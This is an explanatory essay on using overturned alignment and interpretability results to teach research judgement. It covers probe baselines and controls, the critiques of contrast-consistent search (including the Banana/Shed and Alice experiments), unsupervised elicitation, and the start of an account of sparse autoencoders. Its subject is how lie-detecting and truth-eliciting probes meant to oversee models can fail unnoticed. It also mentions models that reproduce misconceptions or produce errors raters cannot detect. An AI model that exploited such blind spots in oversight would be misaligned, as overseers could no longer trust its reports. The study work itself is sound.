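# Teaching research taste with overturned alignment results

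## Research taste, baselines and what it means for a result to be overturned

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Interpretability, an overlapping field, studies the computations inside a trained model, partly in the hope of checking a system's beliefs and aims directly instead of guessing at them from its answers. Some results in these fields drew wide interest but were later refuted, weakened or disputed when other researchers repeated the work with an extra comparison or a wider range of tests. For people who train new researchers, this raises the questions of whether students should learn from such results and whether a student could have predicted that they would fail.

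### Research taste and why it comes slowly

Such lessons would have to improve a kind of judgement that researchers call taste. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, defined it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. This was a rough note, and he warned that the definition might not hold up on further thought. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave a broader account in 2025. He included every open-ended decision in a project where no quick check will give the answer, such as which problem to take on, which odd result to investigate, and which experiment will distinguish between two explanations.

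The broader sense fits overturned results better, since a student reading a paper is mostly deciding whether to believe it and which experiment to run next. It is also close to how Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the automation of AI development, uses the term. The essay counts choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends as a human advantage "for now".

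Olah and Nanda agree that taste is hard to learn because feedback is slow. Researchers usually have to carry out an idea to learn whether it was good, which often takes months, so they get feedback on only a few ideas a year. Nanda compares the learner to a neural network with very little training data, and sorts skills by how quickly feedback arrives. A researcher may notice a badly designed experiment within hours or days, a poor choice of problem only after months, and a poor choice of direction perhaps after years.

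Olah's exercises give students feedback with less effort, but the feedback is noisier. A student lists ideas and asks a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, or watches what happens when somebody else publishes an idea the student once had. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) helps show how noisy a mentor's score can be. Ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals, with four researchers judging each. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of those talks to trace 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty,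 and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal. One language model wrote all of the proposals, and many pairs were probably close in quality. Where a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83%, though on only 18 pairs.

An overturned result offers a different kind of feedback. Someone has already spent months producing the comparison the original paper lacked, so a reader can check a first impression of that paper against it in an afternoon. Nanda also recommends studying the flaws in published papers. Whether students learn from this is a separate, empirical question.

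### Probes, baselines and controls

Much of the evidence in interpretability comes from activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A language model produces a list of these, often thousands long, for each word or word fragment at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses such a list, $h$, to predict whether some property is present. It multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and classifies the property as present if the total $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio and still compares newer designs with them.

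A probe's score is easier to obtain than to interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A slightly more detailed invented example shows why the score alone cannot answer that question.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model internally distinguishes harmful requests from innocent ones. It sets aside 1,000 test messages, half of each kind, and trains an elaborate new classifier on the model's activations for other messages. The classifier sorts 90% of the test messages correctly. Answering "harmful" every time would score 50%, so 90% looks like a discovery. Then a student trains a second classifier using only the word counts of each message, without the model, and it scores 89%.

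The word counter is a baseline, a simpler method on the same task that the new method must beat to show that it adds something. The gap here is ten messages in a thousand, and the sampling error on each score is about one percentage point, so the word counter could easily come out ahead on a fresh set of test messages. The 90% figure is correct, but it no longer supports the inference drawn from it, because the presence of words like "poison" accounts for nearly the whole score, and a method can detect those words without looking inside a model.

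Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, turn this comparison into a ratio. They start from a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the commonest answer, and calculate how much of the distance from there to the published method a baseline covers. For the invented example:

$$\frac{\text{baseline} - \text{trivial}}{\text{method} - \text{trivial}} = \frac{89 - 50}{90 - 50} = 97.5\%$$

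The example is plausible. Ellington and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. The median across tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 the baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning method. Some of these baselines were arguably not simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used a neural-network library, and the restrictions were mostly practical: no pretrained weights, no graphics processor and half an hour of running time. The model could also read the published score for most tasks. Even so, a third of the published methods did no better than a script written under these limits, and they came from some of the most selective journals in science, well outside alignment.

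A control, unlike a baseline, is a run in which the claimed effect should vanish. The team in the example could apply its classifier to a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing about harm. If the classifier still scores 85% there, most of the 90% comes from the messages and from fitting the classifier, and the model's training contributes little. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information even from random features.

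Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised another control, which leaves the network unchanged but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising the assignments. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity. More flexible probes often had high accuracy but low selectivity, which suggests that they were memorising surface patterns. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences.

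Even a probe that passes these checks supports a limited claim. Belinkov's main complaint is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it can find information that the model never uses to produce its answers. Failure is inconclusive too. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a property a linear probe misses may still be present at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. And a tie with a baseline holds only for the test that produced it. If the team tried its 90% classifier on requests in a second language, the word counter might drop to chance while the classifier stayed at 80%. That would show an advantage for the method, though a more specific one than the team first announced.

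### Refuted, narrowed and disputed claims

A reversal is later work that refutes, narrows or seriously disputes a published claim. Psychologists sometimes use the word more strictly. In FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a crowdsourced list of findings in social science, a reversal is an effect that points the opposite way when somebody repeats the study, and most failed replications are labelled "not replicated". Hardly any disputed results in alignment research have changed direction like this, so the wider meaning is more useful.

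A claim is refuted when later work shows it to be false as stated. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls for machine learning conferences to publish refutations and collects examples from across the field. One is a prize-winning 2022 paper on dataset condensation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller one. The paper claimed that this also protected the privacy of the people in the data, but very little of that claim held up. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, that a standard technique dominated it, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove.

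A narrowed claim keeps a core that is true. The experiment reproduces and the numbers stand, but the conclusion holds under fewer conditions than readers took away. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of model collapse, the prediction that generative models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. The original experiments trained each new model exclusively on material from the one before it. When later researchers mixed real data with the generated data, they found little or no degradation. (Several of those researchers are among the co-authors of *Position*, so this is one side's summary of the argument.)

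Narrowing is probably the most common outcome for an interpretability claim, if only because so many claims start out too broad. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the usual forms of overreach: inferring causes from a probe alone, claiming to have found "the" circuit (the set of components behind a behaviour) without testing alternatives, and generalising from a single dataset. Its annotators compared the strength of 186 claims with that of the methods behind them. The four language models among the annotators judged that between 34% and 51% of the claims they rated were too strong. The annotators agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough.

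A claim is disputed when informed people have seen the objection and still disagree, or when nobody has run the experiment that would decide it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a prize-winning 2023 paper on optimisation whose central idea, according to Francesco Orabona, one of their co-authors, was eight years old. They report this as Orabona's claim and record no verdict. Disputes like this can stay open for a long time in machine learning, because the large conferences have no editorial board that could withdraw a paper or attach a correction after acceptance. Things have improved somewhat. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, gave reproducibility studies an official track for the first time, and its *MLRC 2026* announcement describes reproducibility as "not a binary outcome".

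These labels apply to individual claims, and a single paper usually makes several. One claim may be false while another holds up, so it makes little sense to ask whether a paper is refuted without saying which claim. A claim's label can also change when somebody answers the critics.

None of this is fraud. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), which covers biomedical and behavioural research with US public health funding, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. AI laboratories mostly fall outside its scope, but the distinction is sensible for them too. A team that omits a baseline has usually reported exactly what it did. The distinction matters in a classroom because students need different skills to detect each problem. A careful reader can notice that an honest paper lacks a comparison,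 but the same check may not reveal invented data, because the baseline can be invented too.

A reversal also differs from a sensible bet that did not pay off. Suppose an idea has a one in five chance of working and would save the field several years if it did. Trying it is good judgement even though it will probably fail, and if the team reports the failure, there is no false claim to reverse. A team can also pick an excellent problem and then overstate what it found. A student who concludes from a reversal that the whole line of work was foolish has confused the choice of problem with the quality of the evidence. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes that confusion easy. It is fairer to judge the researchers by warning signs, meaning features of the paper or its reception that gave reason for doubt before the reversal.

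### Worked examples and erroneous examples

Teachers have two standard formats for showing students someone else's reasoning. A worked example is a problem with a full step-by-step solution, which students study before attempting similar problems alone. An erroneous example is a worked solution containing a mistake that students have to find and explain. A teacher can turn the story of the 90% classifier into an erroneous example by leaving out the word counter, presenting the rest as a finished argument that the model recognises harm, and asking students what is wrong with it. If the teacher includes the ending, the story is only a cautionary tale, because students have no mistake left to find.

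Educational psychologists have tested erroneous examples in experiments, but a textbook exercise is tidier than an overturned result because the person who wrote it planted the mistake and knows what it is. A refuted claim comes close to such an exercise, since a later paper can serve as the answer key. A narrowed claim is harder to mark because the student has to say how much of the claim the evidence supports, and a disputed claim has no answer key.

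The material comes from five cases in alignment and interpretability. The first is contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe for truth without labels. The second is sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The other three are interpretability methods applied to untrained networks, the attempt to locate and edit individual facts inside a language model, and systems that describe a model's activations in words.

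## Finding truth in a model without labels: contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to detect truth without labels. CCS instead requires a linear probe to give consistent answers to a statement and its negation.

Burns and colleagues were worried about models with more knowledge than the people overseeing them. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They argued that making models more capable would probably not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective. If such a model still represents internally what is true, a probe could detect it. But overseers cannot label examples to train the probe on the questions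 where they most need help, because they do not know the answers. A probe trained on human labels might also learn to predict what a human would say instead of what is true, and nobody could tell the difference on questions that humans get right.

Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Burns and colleagues proposed solving it using the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true. They conjectured that few features other than truth inside a language model would follow this rule, so searching for features that do should find truth. Most later criticism concerns that conjecture.

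### How the method works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions. Each question becomes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each.

Those activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues removed the first. They averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted that average from each of them, then did the same for the "No" texts. This step, called normalisation, depends on the right answer being sometimes yes and sometimes no. If it were always yes, every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false, and the subtraction should remove the difference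 in truth along with the difference in wording.

The probe then turns each normalised activation $h$ into a probability, $p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

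The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term, the confidence loss, adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.2 to the "No" text. The loss is $[0.9 - 0.8]^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. A probe that gives 0.4 to every text gets $[0.4 - 0.6]^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$. No other constant gives a lower loss, so 0.20 is the lowest loss a probe can get if it has learned nothing.

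Now take a probe that tracks whether the question contains the letter z. For questions with a z it gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and for all other questions it gives 0 and 1. Both terms vanish for every pair. The loss is 0, which is the lowest possible, and a perfect truth detector can only tie with it. (The probe does have to give opposite outputs to the two texts. If it gave 1 to both, the loss would be 2.)

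To answer a question, the researcher averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. For the cats this gives 0.85, which is above 0.5 and so means yes. A probe that swaps the two values, giving 0.2 and 0.9, has the same loss of 0.05 but the opposite answer, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the test labels. In an appendix, they described a possible way to avoid this. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, a sentence asserting both must be false, so the side where the probe puts that sentence is the false one.

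### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, which they treated as a ceiling. When they reworded the prompt, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as the accuracy of asking directly. CCS trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it was finding something that different tasks share.

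The experiment closest to the original worry used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. That is the result one would hope for from a lie detector, but the list barely changed most other models' accuracy, and a list of correct answers had much the same effect as the wrong ones. The odd format may therefore have hurt UnifiedQA more than the falsehoods did. The paper reports both caveats and says that CCS was not tested on a model that was actively lying, because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test.

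The paper quickly became popular among alignment researchers. A year later, a commenter promoting a critique of CCS on the Alignment Forum, where they discuss their work, recalled that people had often called the method one of the biggest recent advances in the field. The commenter knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start work in this direction.

### A standard method that does nearly as well

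The easiest doubt to raise comes from the paper's own results. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a century-old technique. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each contrast pair, found the direction along which these differences varied most, and classified each question by whether its difference was positive or negative along that direction. This scored 69.2%, and a related method that looks for a direction with two separate clusters scored 69.8%.

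Scott Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, divided these figures by the 71.2% for CCS and got 97% and 98%. He concluded that the contrast pairs accounted for nearly all of CCS's performance and that the new loss added little. These percentages slightly overstate PCA's share, since guessing already scores 50%. Measured from 50%, as in the ratio for the word-counting baseline, PCA still achieves 19.2 of CCS's 21.2 points, or 91%.

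Burns and colleagues disclosed all of this. They presented the PCA result as good news because it suggested that truth is a prominent, easily found feature. The problem was more how readers retold the paper. Emmons wrote that other researchers had repeatedly told him CCS succeeded because of its logical consistency, and had almost never mentioned the contrast pairs.

He also showed, with credit to Nora Belrose, that the two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

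$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. So PCA on contrast pairs does use the logic of negation, but that logic comes from how the researcher builds the pairs.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later tested the loss by training probes with one of its terms removed. On five datasets where full CCS scored between 87% and 100%, the confidence loss alone scored 81% to 100%. The consistency loss alone, which is the only term based on the relation between truth and negation, scored 60% to 70%. They explain that in a direction where the activations hardly vary, every text gets a probability near 0.5, so any two probabilities add up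 to about 1 regardless of what the texts say. The confidence loss favors directions in which the activations vary a lot, which are roughly the directions PCA finds. Schouten and Bloem then replaced CCS with a formula that can be solved exactly, which had similar accuracy and did not depend on a random starting point. Removing one loss term at a time is a short experiment that a student with the original code could have run in 2022.

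### Random probes and twenty directions

In March 2023, Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reports experiments that took similarly little compute and used a modified version of the original code. He tested two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

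Roger first measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, which still had their random initial weights. On some of the easy datasets, they averaged 75%.

Part of the explanation is that each probe is scored both ways round and the better score is kept. A probe that gets 30% right becomes one that gets 70% right, and nothing can score below 50%. This makes little difference if the probe's answers are coin flips. On a test set of 400 questions, the size Burns and colleagues mostly used, the better of the two scores would average about 52%. It makes much more difference when true and false answers form two well-separated clusters. A random direction then usually separates the clusters to some extent, but it is as likely to have them backwards as the right way round. If half the random probes score 75% and half score 25%, they average 50% before flipping and 75% after.

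Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes, because the usual comparison with 50% accuracy is misleading. Burns agreed in a reply under the post, but disputed that CCS had beaten the random probes by only a modest margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on harder datasets or on most other models, and he took their success as a little more evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. Both readings are fair. Compared with a random probe, CCS deserves credit for 20 points on such a dataset instead of 45, but 20 points are hard to gain at that level of accuracy.

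Next, Roger tested whether CCS finds one special direction. Using another idea from Belrose, he trained a series of probes, constraining each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger inferred that there are many truth-like features, and that identifying the one that matches the model's beliefs might be hard.

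Burns replied that he had never claimed to find a unique direction, and he questioned the inference. He cared more about whether the 20 probes ever gave meaningfully different answers. A toy example from the same discussion shows why they might not. If all the true statements are at the point $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and all the false ones are at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$, every coordinate is a perfect classifier and all the coordinates are at right angles, yet there is only one distinction in the data. Roger's own results gave some support to this. When he removed only the direction joining the average true statement to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes dropped to about 50%. The 20 directions are therefore weaker evidence against CCS than they first appear. They do show that a CCS direction is a poor choice for experiments that delete truth from a model, and Burns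 accepted this.

Roger also found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than a constant guess would score. The probe often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, but still reached the correct answer because it rated the correct half higher. The paper's opening figure had shown well-separated probabilities, but the paper did not mention that they came from training data. Burns acknowledged and corrected the omission. He considered the test loss secondary because a method that needs no labels can train on the questions it has to answer. Roger also found that adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J's last layer, although it did not affect a probe trained with labels on the same activations. CCS was less sensitive to the remark when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

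Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, and he called the research direction promising. But he complained that people had got "a bit carried away" with the results.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

The most damaging criticism came from Google DeepMind in December 2023. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) had spent a good deal of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they argued against the conjecture that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency requirement.

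Their first theorem generalises the letter-z probe. Take any yes-no feature of the questions, $h(q)$. The probe that gives $h(q)$ to the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q)$ to the "No" text has a loss of 0, and its averaged answer is exactly $h(q)$. The proof consists of putting these values into the loss and watching the terms cancel. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions that way. To build it, one takes the questions where the original probe disagrees with the desired sorting and subtracts its outputs from 1. (This needs a slightly corrected loss, because the original version has a small bias towards low probabilities.)

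This theory was new, but a suspicious reader could have derived it from the formula in the original paper. Farquhar and colleagues credit Huben with informally raising a related doubt in December 2022, the month the original paper appeared. Huben suggested that language models might contain many truth-like features because they can play roles.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them for a given model, since the activations might contain no usable trace of the letter z, and even if it could, training might not find them. Truth might still be the feature that training finds most easily. But the theorems do rule out any argument that CCS must find truth because of its loss. If CCS does find truth, it is because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, and only experiments can show when that is so.

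The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. They then trained probes from 50 random starting points. On ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) all did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the extra word instead, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations.

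It is not obvious how a CCS probe could learn this, because the extra word is the same in both texts. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same output and incur a high loss. A reader raised this problem under Farquhar and colleagues' companion post on the Alignment Forum. The answer in the thread was that the probe had learned whether the extra word and the answer match in a particular way ("Banana" with "positive", or "Shed" with "negative"). Chinchilla apparently represents that combination along a separate direction, which normalisation does not remove. So the theorem's probe can arise in practice, at least for a feature this obvious.

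The next experiment used a more natural prompt, since real data doesn't end in "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review itself. This time nearly all the CCS probes behaved alike. In a model with extra training to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

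In a third version, Alice never gave an opinion on the question being asked. The examples in the prompt showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then got the company texts wrong, as Alice would have, and did well on everything else. This result is weaker because PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer. Rewording the prompt also affected accuracy. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, though a method for finding what the model knows should not need that instruction.

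In the explicit version, the probe may only have learned whether two words in the prompt match, so Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that CCS reads the beliefs of whichever character is most prominent in the prompt. They also tried to show that CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but they report that the results were inconsistent and accuracy was low. Most of them still put 90–95% on their original hypothesis about other characters' beliefs, which is a lot of confidence after a failed experiment.

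These results refute the conjecture that the consistency requirement singles out truth. The accuracy figures stand, but under narrower conditions than readers assumed, since truth (or sentiment, or topic) has to be the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs. Researchers still disagree about whether a better method of this kind could isolate a model's own knowledge. Burns had argued that even if several truth-like features turned up, there would be few enough to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a capable model to represent the internally consistent views of a great many people and groups, and they see no agreed way to tell which are the model's own. When they polled themselves, they gave a probability of over 95% that CCS is not directly helpful for alignment, but only 70% that this is true of consistency-based methods in general. A strong argument that some loss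 would pick out the model's own knowledge would have changed their minds.

### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

The idea outlived the method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and trained the model itself on labels that it had generated. Burns was one of the co-authors, and so was Roger. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

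$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ measures mutual predictability. For each example, the researcher shows the model all the other examples with their labels and measures the probability it gives to this example's label, then sums the log probabilities. The total is high when the labels all follow from one concept that the model can recognise. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". Without this term, giving every example the same label would score well. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts from about eight examples with random labels. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

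Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on the correct labels for maths solutions and common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chatbot replies is better. ICM was 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with about 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues at first thought the findings were "too good to be true", so they deleted the labels from their data files and reran everything, and one of them replicated the results with separate code.

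They also tested ICM on a case where it had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. ICM did no better than chance, because it can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. Banana and Shed had exposed the same limit in CCS, but this time the limit was reported in the original ICM paper.

The first summary of *Unsupervised Elicitation* reported, as a headline result, that a chat assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained without human labels outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. In the revised paper, which used the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised assistant only matched its counterpart on average. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

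In January 2026, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, again including Roger, tested baselines that used ICM's ingredients without its elaborate search. One baseline trained the model on its own first guesses after removing the contradictions. This alone nearly matched training on correct labels for the maths and chatbot tasks, though not for the misconceptions task. On the chatbot task, showing the model a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of showing it several with correct labels.

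Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code and settings that the original authors confirmed. On the chatbot task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which probably made the untrained model look worse than it was. The contradiction check for the misconceptions task also leaked information. It forced answers to agree whenever their correct labels agreed, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of several others. A careful reader of the released code could have noticed the space and the leak, and testing the simple recipes took only short experiments. The claim that ICM matches correct labels has therefore been narrowed. Simpler methods produce most of the same improvement, and with training sets over ten times larger, correct labels gained about ten points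 while the simple methods gained less or nothing. The team did not run ICM at that size. The reliability of the algorithm itself is in dispute.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers some theoretical support for optimism. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways to search for the set of answers that a pretrained model rates as jointly most likely. It argues that this search acts like a preference for short descriptions, which guards against overfitting, and that a pretrained model provides the best available measure of description length. This helps explain why such methods succeed on ordinary benchmarks. It gives less reason to expect them to avoid errors that are widespread in human writing, because a pretrained model may rate those as likely too.

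*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested for that kind of weakness in CCS, PCA and repeated self-labelling, a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. It also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe learns from labelled examples of an easy task, here simple number comparisons, in the hope that it will transfer to a hard one. The tests changed three features of the usual benchmarks.

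The first change added a distraction. The task was to pick the correct one of two maths solutions, and the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually lowered results by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the damage seems to depend on how salient the distraction is to the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's predictions matched whether the statements leaned left or right more closely than whether they were true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) had proposed fixing this weakness by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the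 prompts that mentioned the professor and found no appreciable improvement.

The second change unbalanced the data. Burns and colleagues had stated that they balanced the labels in every dataset, which requires having labels. A reader could have spotted this problem in the paper, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed in 2023 that imbalance can break the method. Canavan and colleagues tested sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. They measured how well each method ranked the test sequences by how suspicious they were, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. On the maths data, CCS and PCA did worse when every training solution was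 correct, as the account of normalisation predicts. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The account predicts failure there too, so it must be incomplete.

For the third change, the researchers mixed the maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about equally confident on both.

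Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy data with unlabelled hard data, sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues could detect the failures only because they had held back the correct answers for scoring. Nobody has those answers for the tasks these methods are meant for, so a probe that had learned to follow the professor could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

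## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Contrast-consistent search looks for a single property, truth, without labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more ambitious. Researchers train these small networks on a language model's activations, hoping to get a list of the concepts the model uses without naming any in advance. By 2024 much of the interpretability field was working on SAEs. In early 2025 three teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Researchers still disagree about how much this should count against SAEs.

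### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on two hypotheses. One is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. The other, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set. An SAE tries to learn that set and break each activation down into the few directions it contains.

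Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely inactive. The expression inside the brackets is the same weighted sum that a linear probe uses, which makes an SAE in effect a bank of linear probes, often millions of them, that nobody has labelled. The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction $d_i$ and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features:

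$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

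Suppose activations have only two dimensions and an SAE has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. It can rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$ exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 of the third, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours using the third feature alone. The penalty also pushes the SAE to underestimate feature values, which researchers call shrinkage. If $\lambda$ is 1, giving the third feature its correct value of 5 produces a loss of 5, while a value of 4.5 produces a loss of $0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75$. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs.

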